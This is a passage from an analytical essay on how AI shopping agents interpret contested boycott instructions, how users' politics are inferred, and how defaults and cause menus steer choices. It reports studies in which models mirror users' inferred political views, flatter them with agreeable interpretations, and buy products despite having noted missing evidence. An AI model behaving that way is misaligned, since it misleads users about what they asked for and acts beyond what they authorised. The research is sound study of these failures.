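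A proposal by He and colleagues is to rewrite vague rules until interpreters agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that disagreement between models can reflect reasonable disagreement between people, and that making every model agree would hide it. This objection is good against a rule that governs everyone but weaker against one shopper's criterion, because Nora's criterion can become precise without Paul having to adopt it. The public won't converge on one meaning. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system, the proposals included accepting people of all races and sexual orientations, and not training AI "with the principles of DEI".

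### Models notice ambiguity but seldom ask

An agent that is unsure what Paul means could ask him. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested how often ten models ask for clarification, using 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous ("Who played Annie?" has several answers, because there are several films). When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, the models answered more than 95% of the time in most conditions, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

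Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made them ask for clarification even less often. This matters for shopping agents because they search constantly, and a page about one company's discrimination lawsuit can make the instruction look clear when it only supplies one possible meaning. The models also tended to miss ambiguity about scope, or how much a question covers, and much of the ambiguity in "discriminate" is about scope. Su and Cardie used models from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, and newer ones may ask more often. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) finds that larger, more capable models tend to identify more of the valid readings of a question, and a model can only ask about a reading it has identified.

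Newer models do show a similar gap when they shop. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models shopping tasks in which some of the evidence was missing, such as whether a shoe would fit someone with wide feet. Models went ahead and bought even when they had themselves reported that the evidence was missing. (The instructions said that the user didn't want interruptions unless they were necessary, which is a push towards buying, but also roughly what a real customer might say.)

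Telling a model to ask doesn't reliably fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models given only a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. The paper proposes training models instead, with one reward for how much the user's reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer, and another for asking when a query is ambiguous. This training needs examples with a known right answer. For "discriminate", the right answer is whatever the user meant, so a developer would have to collect examples of what people like Nora and people like Paul mean by the word, in comparable numbers.

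The gains from clarification look useful but modest. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clearing up underspecified context would raise agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. It also estimates that agents would use about 7,700 fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) where the problem was competing interpretations. These estimates come from general agent tasks. Clarifying a contested word could well help more, since half of users might otherwise get the wrong reading.

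### Guessing a user's politics

Instead of asking, the system could guess from what it knows about the user. Models can do this. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In each, a scripted user revealed a view on one topic, such as abortion, over several turns of small talk, then asked a direct question about it and pressed twice for an answer. Later the user asked the system to place them on an ideological scale. On average, every system put the users in the right order.

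The systems used this knowledge differently. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. All six systems adapted to the user's taste on the subject of pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt their answers.

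It's not obvious whether a boycott instruction is more like a question about abortion or one about pizza. The topic is political, but the agent only proposes a product, such as a shoe, and states no opinion that a journalist could quote. Timoneda argues that developers' rules mainly constrain direct answers, and that differences between users escape notice because each person sees only their own conversation. If so, mirroring could easily survive in how agents interpret shopping instructions. His evidence for this is limited, though. He tested whether mirroring on abortion carried over to gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned, and reports that it did for one system, Grok.

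Scripted users' political views may be easier to infer than real users' views, but when two models in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) inferred people's political views from their actual conversations, those people tended to rate the results as somewhat or very accurate.

An agent can guess a user's politics correctly and still misread their instruction. Fu and colleagues gave 13 models a description of the user as a member of some political group, a statement of the user's opinion, or both. The description alone moved all 13 towards the group's typical view. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" voiced a left-leaning opinion, two of the models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10. The judges agreed less with each other on these mixed cases, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain, but its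 direction is worrying. Suppose Paul's sister votes as he does, but when she says "discriminate" she is thinking of banks that turn down Black borrowers. An agent that knows how she votes may apply Paul's boycott instead of the one she asked for.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models short biographies of the user and found that stated ideology shifted answers far more than race, gender, age or education, which barely mattered. The risk therefore seems to come mainly from a user history with political content, and a boycott profile creates one.

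### Four ways to settle the reading

A developer can apply one interpretation of the instruction to every user, infer each user's interpretation from their history, ask users what they mean, or show users its interpretation and let them edit it.

| Response | Effort for the user | Privacy | Risk of flattery | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reading | None | Needs no history | Low | The developer |
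| Inferred reading | None | Uses past conversations or purchases | High | The model, on the user's behalf |
| Question | An interruption | Stores the answer | Low, unless the question is leading | The user, among options that the developer words |
| Editable reading | A glance, sometimes a correction | Stores the final wording | Low, if the first draft ignores history | The user, provided they look |

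A fixed reading is easy to apply and check, and users don't have to reveal anything beyond the instruction. But it is bound to be wrong for either Nora or Paul.

The case for inferring what a user means is stronger than the research on sycophancy suggests. An agent shouldn't tell two people what each wants to hear when they ask whether a law is a good idea, but it is supposed to find out what each wants when they give it an instruction. A human assistant who had worked for Nora for years wouldn't ask her what she meant by "discriminate". If nearly everyone with a history like hers means the same thing, guessing saves many people a question.

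But the assistant would know Nora, whereas the model may have evidence only that she resembles other people. Inference works worst for people whose views don't follow party lines, and users can't correct a guess they never see, which is also why *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* opposes silent personalisation. Inference also reduces privacy. European data protection law puts political opinions in a specially protected category, and a user who mentioned abortion to a chatbot months ago may not expect it to affect which shoes they are shown. A stored boycott profile reveals political opinions too, but the user entered them to guide their shopping.

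Another risk is flattery. An agent that has worked out which companies Nora dislikes can choose a definition of discrimination that rules them out. She would get the list she expected and never learn that one of those companies has better protections against discrimination than the shop she uses instead.

Asking lets the user decide, but few users will answer six questions to buy a pair of shoes. The agent can skip any question whose answer wouldn't change the exclusion list. If the only options are Alder, Birch and Cedar, it doesn't need to ask how recent the conduct must be, because all of it is current. One question is enough to distinguish what Nora means from what Paul means: "Do you mean companies that fail to protect some groups, companies that favour some groups, or both?" *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for agents with incomplete instructions, measures how much performance improves per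 question asked, and a developer could use the same measure to decide when the agent should stop asking.

Users could also teach the agent by example. Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people when an agent should buy, ask first or hold off. They could predict the rest of a person's answers fairly well (a median score of 0.79) from 30 to 40 earlier ones. What the system learned about someone's clothes shopping did not carry over to hotel bookings. By analogy, Nora might have to label dozens of companies on their hiring and then start again for lending, which is far more work than answering one question.

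Showing users an interpretation they can edit takes less of their attention than asking them a question, and it gives them something to object to. For Paul, the screen might show: "Avoiding companies with weak protections for gay and transgender staff. Favouring women in hiring doesn't count. Edit." He would probably object at once. But people approve things without reading them, and then whoever wrote the first draft has decided what the instruction means. None of the experiments above tested how often users correct an interpretation they disagree with.

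It is probably best for the agent to draft an interpretation from the user's words alone, show it to the user, and ask one question when plausible interpretations would exclude different companies. The agent then stores the wording the user approved so that the meaning doesn't change with the next search. It could still use the user's history to suggest an interpretation, if it discloses this on the screen. The developer still chooses the wording of the draft and the question, but Nora and Paul have the same chance to be understood.

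### A repeated-prompt test

A developer or an outsider can measure how much of an interpretation comes from the user and how much from the system. They can send the same instruction many times with different user histories and count how often each interpretation appears. Timoneda's design is a good one to follow. It used 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user. Two AI judges from different companies classified the answers, and a person checked a sample.

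Suppose a tester gives a shopping agent the instruction "avoid companies that discriminate" 100 times with Nora's history and 100 times with Paul's. Each run starts afresh, and the agent must write out its criterion before it shops. The numbers are invented.

| Reading | Nora's history | Paul's history |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks protections or has dropped diversity programmes | 80 | 45 |
| Weighs race or sex in hiring | 5 | 40 |
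| Has lost a discrimination case in court | 15 | 15 |

The share of readings that would have been the same under either history is the sum of the smaller number in each row:

S = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.65.

So 65% of the readings depend on the model and its set-up, including the system prompt and the search tool, not the user. The other 35% changed with the history. An agent that ignored history would score close to 100%, and one that perfectly followed each user's meaning, when two users meant opposite things, would score 0.

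Neither extreme is neutral in itself, so the makeup of the 65% matters. Nora's reading accounts for 45 of the 65 points and Paul's for only 5, so the system leans towards Nora's meaning before it has any information about the user. A third batch of runs with an empty history would check this. The agent interpreted Nora correctly in 80 runs out of 100 and Paul in 40, so it was less reliable for Paul even though it adapted to both.

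We can also use the counts to estimate how stable the reading is. If Paul typed his sentence on two different days, the chance of getting the same reading twice would be 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15², or about 39%. For Nora it would be about 67%. Averages would hide these differences. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that tells each side what it wants to hear can all have the same average position.

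With 100 runs for each history, chance alone produces some difference. The 95% margin on the 35-point shift is about 13 points either way, so the shift is real but its size is uncertain. As a control, the tester can compare two histories that differ only in something nonpolitical, such as running and cooking, and measure how far the score falls below 100%. The tester should also use several invented people like Nora and several like Paul, since any one of them may have an odd history, and include someone like Paul's sister.

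The result applies only to the version tested. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. A developer that updates its model can change the meaning of "discriminate" in thousands of stored profiles without editing them, unless each profile states the meaning its owner approved.

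## Setting the default for users who choose nothing

However well an agent interprets boycott instructions, its developer still has to decide what it does for people who never give one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopping agent has 100 million users. Five million of them set criteria, and 95 million never open the settings. The developer has let 5% of its users make a political choice and has made it for the other 95%. (Fund managers that offer investors a choice of voting policies have the same problem with investors who never pick one.)

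The default can therefore matter more to a company than all the users' criteria put together. If all 5 million users who set criteria decided to avoid Alder, it would lose at most 5 million customers. If the default turned away 6% of the other 95 million, Alder would lose 5.7 million. Some of those 95 million also have opinions. If the agent's users boycott as often as the Americans in Numerator's survey, 38 million of the 100 million have boycotted something in the past year, and at least 33 million of those have the default.

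### How firmly people stick to defaults

The 95 million might not all accept a new default, since an unpopular one would send more people to the settings. Researchers usually measure a default's effect by comparing people who must opt in to something with people who have it unless they opt out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 such comparisons, with 73,675 participants. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). Where the choice was yes or no, pre-selecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. The results varied a lot, though. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons and no clear effect in ten, and they backfired in two.

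Defaults influenced purchasing decisions more than environmental ones. The researchers speculate that this may be because people hold environmental preferences more firmly. A boycott default involves both shopping and principle, so it's hard to say which result applies.

Defaults also worked better when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or the status quo. This is awkward for a developer that excludes Alder by default, because users may take the exclusion as advice. The exclusion would probably have the most influence on users who trust the developer, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them. If Nora's side and Paul's differ in how much they trust technology companies, the default will affect one side more than the other.

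Green electricity is the closest case to a boycott that anyone has studied at scale, because households pay a little more on principle. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomised trial in Germany. It covered nearly 42,000 households, and the green option cost about $21 more a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. Half the households had to click a button to get green energy and half had to unclick it, but the screens were otherwise the same. Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future* reports that 7% of households chose green energy when they had to opt in, compared with 69% when they had to opt out.

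The effect of a default can also last. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, studied a Swiss utility that moved all its household customers to a fairly green contract in 2013 and offered them four alternatives. Customers could switch by phone, letter, email or online. Four years later, more than 75% still had the default contract.

### Corrections for publication bias

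These averages may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found, if anything, that large effects were missing from the literature, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a different and broader collection of studies, covering all kinds of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that don't remove any option. Their correction for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, it cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any average effect.

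Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, used a similar method on attempts to change people's environmental behaviour and found an average effect of zero. The small group they label nudges did better, but its effect still halved, from 0.35 to 0.17, with an interval that reached zero.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that the original studies are too different for either the raw or the corrected average to mean anything. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. When the data contain many small positive effects and few negative ones, the model implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. They may have, but the same pattern could appear if most nudges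 do a little good and a few do a lot. In the same corrected models, the positive effects still average between 0.26 and 0.44.

The objections are fair, though none of these corrections isolates defaults. A gap of 62 points among 42,000 randomly assigned households is also not due to chance, although people probably cite that trial partly because its gap was so large. But a boycott default would be worth worrying about even if its effect were small. If the correction for the class of nudges that includes defaults also applied to the 27 points, it would cut them to about a fifth, or 5.6 points. A default exclusion would then still decide what 5.6 million of the 100 million users avoid, which is more than the number who set criteria. The harsher correction for nudges of all kinds, which cuts the effect to about a tenth, would leave about 2.5 million.

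### Defaults in search engines and AI products

Recent evidence from software is less extensive. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) offered a group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% accepted. They could then switch back, but Bing's share among them was still 46% two months later. Of those who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. The researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. Three of the researchers previously worked at Microsoft Research, which belongs to Bing's owner, and a fourth has consulted for Google on litigation. Inattention is likely to be a bigger problem with a shopping agent's exclusions, because people can see which search engine they are using more easily than they can see what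 an agent has left out.

*Imposing AI* and *Environmental Slow AI* describe defaults in AI products themselves. *Imposing AI* (2025) collects examples of AI features that companies turn on for everyone and make awkward to turn off, such as an AI summary field that the note-taking app Notion adds to new databases. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) notes that ChatGPT keeps a user's conversation history unless the user deletes it. Neither paper measures how many people change these settings, so the 95 million in the example could be too high or too low.

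Users who don't want to choose settings might ask the agent to choose for them, but they may still end up with the default. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had language models choose between options in a table, with nudges such as a default option or highlighted information. The nudges swayed the models considerably more than they sway people, and changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Newer models may be more resistant. If they aren't, an agent told to "set this up for me" will probably accept whatever its developer already filled in.

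### Is "no exclusions" a neutral starting point?

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudges, argue that some default is unavoidable. In their best-known example, a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and the order affects what people eat. Ghesla and colleagues note that many countries require utilities to supply households that never pick an electricity contract, so somebody has to choose one for them. A shopping agent likewise has to search some set of companies when a user who has set no boycott criteria asks for shoes.

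But a choice can be unavoidable without being partisan. Every country has to decide which side of the road people drive on, and neither option favours a political party. Sunstein and Thaler's argument shows that the developer is responsible for the default, but not whether the default favours Nora or Paul.

The case for "no exclusions" is that ordinary shops already work this way. A shoe shop doesn't hide Nike from customers who might object to it, and nobody thinks the shop has endorsed Nike's politics. People who ask an agent for cheap running shoes have asked it to search by price, and would reasonably be annoyed if it skipped the cheapest pair for political reasons. People also choose whether to boycott a company, and someone who has never heard of Alder hasn't decided to avoid it.

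Critics can reply that an agent, unlike a shop, works for the buyer, and that a friend who did Nora's shopping would take her opinions into account. The default also suits people who are content with how companies behave, while anyone who objects has to find the settings. Ranking by price can even reward the conduct that people object to, for example if a company's prices are low because it underpays its staff. The feeling that "no exclusions" is normal may itself be a default effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive.

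The critics are right that "no exclusions" isn't neutral between people who boycott and people who don't. Whether it is neutral between political sides is a separate question. Nora and Paul are both unhappy with the default, and each has to take the same steps to change it. At times more people on one side will need to take those steps, as was true of Democrats in the 2025 Harris polls.

The best argument for this default may be that users can see its mistakes. If Nora hasn't set any criteria and the agent proposes a pair from Alder, she can see the company's name and decline. If the agent wrongly excludes Alder, she doesn't see that anything was left out. Users therefore have more chances to correct a default that leaves companies in than one that takes them out.

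### The alternatives

A developer could instead exclude only companies that a court has found liable, infer a profile from each user's past behaviour, or make everyone answer a question before the first purchase. The table compares these three options with "no exclusions" on the three tests.

| Default | Aim | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | Passes if the reason is nonpolitical | Passes between political sides, though boycotters have more to do than other users | Depends on the baseline |
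| Court findings only | Passes if the developer would accept findings that help either side | Doubtful, because the law fits some complaints better than others | Fails if one side's complaints succeed more often |
| Inferred profile | Passes if the developer wants only to match users' wishes | Passes only if the guesses are equally accurate for every side | Likely to fail, because the larger side gains more leverage |
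| Compulsory question | Passes if the reason for asking is nonpolitical | Passes if the wording and options serve every side equally well | Likely to fail, because the sides differ in size and in how often they boycott |

The effect of a "no exclusions" default depends on the baseline. It changes nothing compared with an agent that has no boycott setting, but compared with what users would choose if asked, it sends money to companies that some of them would have excluded. One political side may have more of those users than the other.

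A default that excludes only companies with court findings against them spares the developer from judging companies itself. Judges have heard evidence from both parties, the rulings are public, and plenty of users would be glad to avoid proven offenders. But a company that settles stays off the list even if it did the same thing as one that lost in court. The standard also fits Nora's complaint about Alder poorly, because the law does. And it enrolls 95 million people in a boycott they never asked for, and some of them will pay more as a result. In the Swiss study, about half of the poorest default customers would have preferred a cheaper contract, compared with about a third of the richest. Ghesla and colleagues call the green default a hidden tax on the poor. A default boycott could have the same effect whenever the excluded company is the cheapest.

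**An inferred profile.** A single default for everyone will suit some people badly. One inferred from each user's past behaviour might suit them better without asking them to do anything. But the objections to guessing a user's politics are stronger here than when the user has typed an instruction, because this user hasn't asked for a boycott at all. Past behaviour is also poor evidence of what people want if a default produced it. In the Bing experiment, search histories alone would suggest that everyone who stayed with Bing liked it, including the 42% who had forgotten to leave or couldn't be bothered. Similarly, Nora may have bought from Alder for years because it came first in the results, and an inferred profile could count those purchases as approval and lead the agent to show her more of Alder.

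Requiring users to say whether they want to boycott any companies comes closest to keeping the promise that users decide. The agent could ask, "Are there companies you want me to avoid?", and give "No" as much space on the screen as "Yes". This treats contented and discontented users alike, since both have to click once. But many people would click whatever let them continue shopping fastest, and if there were a "Not now" button, the agent would still need a default for those who clicked it. The question may also prompt people to boycott who would never have thought of it, and the companies they boycott would be unlikely to consider that neutral.

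People's choices are also limited by what they know. When Allcott and colleagues made Google users pick a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Among users who had first accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they had to choose. The researchers' model suggests that a choice screen helps people more after they have tried the alternative. A shopping agent could likewise start with no exclusions and ask about boycotts after a user's third or fourth purchase, when the user has seen which companies it tends to suggest. This seems better than asking at sign-up, though nobody appears to have tested it on a boycott setting.

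### How a bad default shows

A default is bad if it gives people something they would reject if they thought about it. A developer can detect this by making some users choose and comparing them with similar users who never did. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ-donation experiment that made this comparison. When participants had to choose, 79% chose to donate, compared with 82% when donation was the default and 42% when non-donation was. The donor default gave nearly the same result as asking people.

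Ghesla and colleagues ran a version of this test on real customers, using a survey that offered the utility's five contracts with no default. Of 892 households on the default contract, 69% picked a different one (371 a cheaper one and 246 a greener one). The default probably doesn't explain all of that mismatch, because the survey choices were hypothetical and 40% of the households that had actively chosen their own contract also picked a different one. Whether households picked a cheaper or greener contract depended partly on their politics. With other characteristics held constant, each step to the right on an 11-point left-right scale raised the odds of picking a cheaper contract by about 14% and lowered the odds of picking a greener one by about 18%.

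A shopping agent could run the test on actual purchases. The developer would pick a group of new users at random and make them answer the boycott question, while leaving another random group with the default. Random assignment matters because people who open the settings by themselves are unusual, and probably more political than the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the default group's shoes come from Alder, but only 34.3% of those bought by the group that had to choose. If the 5% who would have set criteria anyway behave the same in both groups, the whole gap comes from the other 95%. Among them the gap is

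5.7 / 0.95 = 6 percentage points.

The developer should then briefly survey both groups about their political views and look at each side's results separately. If the question reduces purchases from Alder by 12 points among people like Nora, but purchases from Birch by only 3 points among people like Paul, the default fits Nora's side less well than Paul's.

A large gap could also mean that being asked pushed people into boycotts they don't much care about. The developer can check by asking again a month later and counting how many keep their criteria. A small gap doesn't prove that the default is good either. Google's default looked like an excellent fit when only 1.2% of its users left, but it looked like a much weaker one after some users had tried Bing.

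## Composing the menu of causes

Many users who want to boycott something would rather tick a box than write their own criterion, so developers have a good reason to offer a menu of causes. Somebody then has to decide which causes to include, what to call them, how finely to divide them and which to put first. Any of these decisions can influence what users choose, even when they choose freely.

The bluntest way for developers to steer users is to leave a cause off the menu, and a subtler way is to choose the headings. AppGoblin's *Boycott* (2026) describes an iPhone app, released in April 2026, that sorts causes under seven headings: Conflict & Politics, Environment, Labour, Animal Welfare, Tech & Privacy, Rights & Justice, and Health & Corporate. An environmentalist knows where to look, but someone who wants to avoid companies that lobby for gun control has to guess, and may conclude that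 the app is for other people even if it includes that cause. The wording of each box matters too. A box that excludes Birch could read "Discriminates against men" or "Gives women preference in hiring". Paul would tick the first without hesitation, but many people might take the second as a reason to shop at Birch.

### Splitting a cause into more boxes

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, showed that people tend to spread money and choices over whatever categories they see, which psychologists call partition dependence. If an employee divides her savings evenly among the options on a form, she puts two thirds of the money into stocks when the form lists domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds, but one third when it lists stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds.

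The way a menu groups its options seems to affect choices even when people can pick only one. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein asked 299 people to choose one of six charities to receive a $10 donation, knowing that some of their choices would be carried out. Three charities worked for animals and three for the environment. One version of the menu listed each animal charity on its own line and put the environmental charities together on a single line, and the other did the reverse. When the animal charities had separate lines, 85.4% of people chose one of them, compared with 52.9% when they shared a line. Menus of films, books and magazines gave similar results, and the average gap was 36 percentage points.

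Tannenbaum and colleagues first suspected that separate lines attract more attention, but a later experiment didn't support this. Their evidence favours a social explanation, that people assume whoever wrote the menu gave separate lines to the options others usually choose. A new user who saw five boxes for Nora's complaints and one for Paul's would then be likely to infer that other users choose Nora's more often, whether or not they do.

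The effect is probably smaller for boycotts, because people usually care more about discrimination than about which magazine they get, and stronger preferences can reduce the effect (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020, *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*). Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear sign of it in three experiments in which 300 participants chose sweets from differently arranged bowls. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* records a mostly successful 2025 replication of a related effect, in which categories influence people's estimates of probability, though the effects were weaker than in the original.

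Here is an invented menu for a shopping agent:

- Has dropped its diversity programme
- Has no written protections for transgender staff
- Gives no benefits to same-sex partners
- Pays women less than men for the same work
- Has few women or minorities in senior jobs
- Favours some groups over others

The first five boxes are for people like Nora and the last is for people like Paul. His complaint would divide just as easily into hiring goals, women-only training schemes, preferences for minority-owned suppliers, managers' bonuses for meeting diversity targets, and compulsory diversity training.

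Suppose the agent asks users to divide 100 points among the boxes according to how much each matters to them. A simple model treats the answer as a mixture of the user's own opinion and an even spread. If *p* is the share that the user would give to Nora's side on a balanced menu, and *w* is the weight of the even spread, the share that Nora's side gets is

w × 5/6 + (1 − w) × p.

For an undecided user, with *p* at one half and *w* at an invented 0.3, this gives 0.25 + 0.35, or 60 points. If the developer instead splits Paul's side into five boxes and merges Nora's into one, the same user gives Nora's side only 40 points. Nora and Paul have a *w* near zero, since neither would back the other's cause because of a layout. The layout mainly steers people without a settled view, such as those who said yes to boycotting because the agent asked. The effect may also be weaker when people can tick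 as many boxes as they like, because ticking one doesn't stop them from ticking another.

But the menu disadvantages Paul even if it doesn't sway anyone. Nora can tick precisely the conduct she objects to. A man who minds Birch's hiring preference but has no quarrel with training schemes for women has to accept the whole of "Favours some groups over others" or leave it blank. So by the standard of treatment, Nora has the better tool. The boxes also differ in reach. If each excludes 10% of companies, and the exclusions are unrelated, a user who ticks all five of Nora's boxes excludes

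1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

of companies, while one who ticks Paul's excludes 10%. (Real complaints overlap, so the first figure would be lower.)

Giving each side the same number of boxes is sensible but only a partial correction. Not every cause has an opposite, some disputes have three sides, and a developer could pad one side with criteria that hardly any company would meet. A better rule is to split both sides' causes into equally specific boxes, so that if a box for Nora names one practice, so does a box for Paul.

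There is less evidence on the effect of order. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the grouped line first for some participants and last for others, and it made no reliable difference, but their menus had only four lines. On a phone, a menu of sixty causes may show six before the user has to scroll, which makes the other 54 harder to find. Ohio and California rotate the order of candidates' names between ballots so that nobody is always first, and an agent could just as easily shuffle its causes for each user. If the agent lists causes alphabetically instead, a developer who chooses their names can still influence which ones come first.

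### Who writes and ranks the causes in boycott apps

Apps that check products against boycott lists have faced these decisions for more than a decade. Buycott, which the programmer Ivan Pardo released in 2013, came closest to political neutrality. Users scan a product's barcode to learn whether the company behind it conflicts with any "campaign" they have joined. Digital Trends' *‘Buycott’ App Review* found "Avoid Koch Industries" and "Support Koch Industries" on the same list (the Koch brothers financed conservative and libertarian causes), as well as campaigns for stricter gun control and for the Second Amendment.

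Users wrote the campaigns. According to *Mobile activism, material imaginings, and the ethics of the edible* (Eli, Dolan and colleagues, 2016), a user picked a category from a list, wrote a title of up to 50 characters and a short description, named the companies, and gave a reason and a source for each. Pardo told Forbes, "I don't think it's Buycott's role to tell people what to buy." But he got the idea from wanting to trace products to the Koch brothers, and Forbes introduced the app as a way to boycott them and Monsanto. One campaign in the article, which demanded labels on genetically modified food, grew from 7,352 members to 80,951 in just over three weeks.

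Buycott, rather than its members, decided which campaigns a newcomer saw first. Petrin (2016), in *The Buyer's Dilemma*, reports Buycott's explanation that an algorithm picked the featured campaigns by how many people were joining and how fast. All of them were liberal causes. Users had to search for the campaigns for gun rights and against unions, even though these had more members than many of the featured ones.

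A ranking formula can favor some causes over others without containing any politics. In an invented example, an old campaign has 50,000 members and gains 100 a week, while a new one has 5,000 and gains 1,000 a week. A ranking that gives enough weight to weekly growth puts the new campaign on the front page, where more people see it and join. Such a ranking therefore favors causes in the news over causes that people have supported for years. Petrin wondered whether the liberal front page was also driving conservatives away, which would have made the next front page even more liberal.

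Buycott does well on neutrality of aim, since nothing suggests Pardo chose the formula to help liberals. In August 2014, when a campaign to boycott Israel became the most talked-about in the app, he insisted that Buycott was a neutral platform and said he offered advice to anyone who wanted to start a campaign. Its record on neutrality of treatment is mixed. Everyone had the same form and formula, but a supporter of gun rights had a harder time finding the tool than a supporter of food labels did. A developer could have fixed that by putting a search box on the first screen or showing opposed campaigns together.

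Letting users write the campaigns also makes quality uneven. A campaign against dolphin hunting, which Buycott recommended to newcomers and which more than 13,000 people had joined, listed 79 companies. According to Petrin, the only reason it gave for listing them was that they were Japanese-owned. By contrast, Petrin found the largest campaign against Israel, started by a British 16-year-old, much better researched than its rivals. People on different sides of a dispute can join campaigns equally easily and still get tools of very different quality, depending on how careful each side's volunteers are. Buycott is still available, and its App Store listing now credits non-profit organisations for campaigns, though users can still create their own.

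Two newer apps started with a cause and added choice later. Ahmed Bashbash, a Palestinian software engineer in Hungary, built No Thanks after his brother died in Gaza, and reports 14 million downloads. GreatReporter's *No Thanks* describes the app's latest version, which lets users keep a personal boycott list and join community campaigns. The scanner checks these along with a core list that only the No Thanks team can edit, so users can add companies but can't remove the team's. That is reasonable for a campaign that is open about its cause. In a shopping agent that claimed to be neutral, a core list like this would be the developer's own boycott, and users could only add to it.

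Adil Abbuthalha launched Boycat in January 2024, starting with companies linked to Israel. A year later, The New Arab (2025) reported that Boycat planned to add campaigns on the Uyghurs, Congo and the climate. It also reported that Boycat had more than a million users and had kept $150 million from Israel-linked companies. Boycat now estimates that it has redirected $500 million, based on active users and average spending, not a count of purchases. All of these figures appear to be Boycat's own.

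Boycat also has an AI shopping assistant, which is the closest any of these apps comes to a shopping agent with a boycott setting. Users can ask for any product in their own words, but they can't set the boycott criteria that way. The assistant filters the results by one list, the brands that the BDS movement (a campaign for boycotts of and sanctions against Israel) has flagged. The main app gives users more control, including a boycott level for each campaign, but even a cause that the user picked can come with a default. A reviewer quoted in App Store's *Boycat* complained that one campaign always went back to level 2.

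### A larger trial with investors' votes

Fund managers have tried to avoid politics by giving users a choice on a much larger scale. An index fund holds shares in every company in an index, and the shares carry votes on directors, executive pay and shareholder proposals, some about climate or diversity. The manager normally casts those votes, and so gets blamed for them. In 2022 BlackRock, the largest manager, began letting big institutional clients choose how to vote. Vanguard followed in February 2023 with a programme for individual investors, partly because of growing polarisation over environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, according to VISTA Today's *Vanguard Expands Investor Choice Program, Adding 17 Funds* (2026).

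Vanguard's investors pick a voting policy from a menu rather than voting on each question, and the fund votes their share accordingly. The table gives each policy's share of the assets whose owners made a choice (Vanguard 2026).

| Policy | Who decides the vote | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | Each company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | Glass Lewis, a firm that advises on votes | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
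| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Egan-Jones, another such firm | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | The fund, under its trustees' policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Mirror Voting | Other shareholders, in proportion | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Not Voting | Nobody | 2% | 2% | withdrawn | withdrawn |

For its first two years the menu had a policy for investors who favoured ESG proposals but none written for those who objected to them. The Egan-Jones policy, which Vanguard added in 2025, rejects environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly contribute to a company's revenue. Investors holding 23% of participating assets chose it immediately, and the shares of the three main existing policies all fell. The programme also covered more funds that year, so the new option may not explain all of the change. But a developer could have learned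 little from the earlier choices about how many people wanted such a policy.

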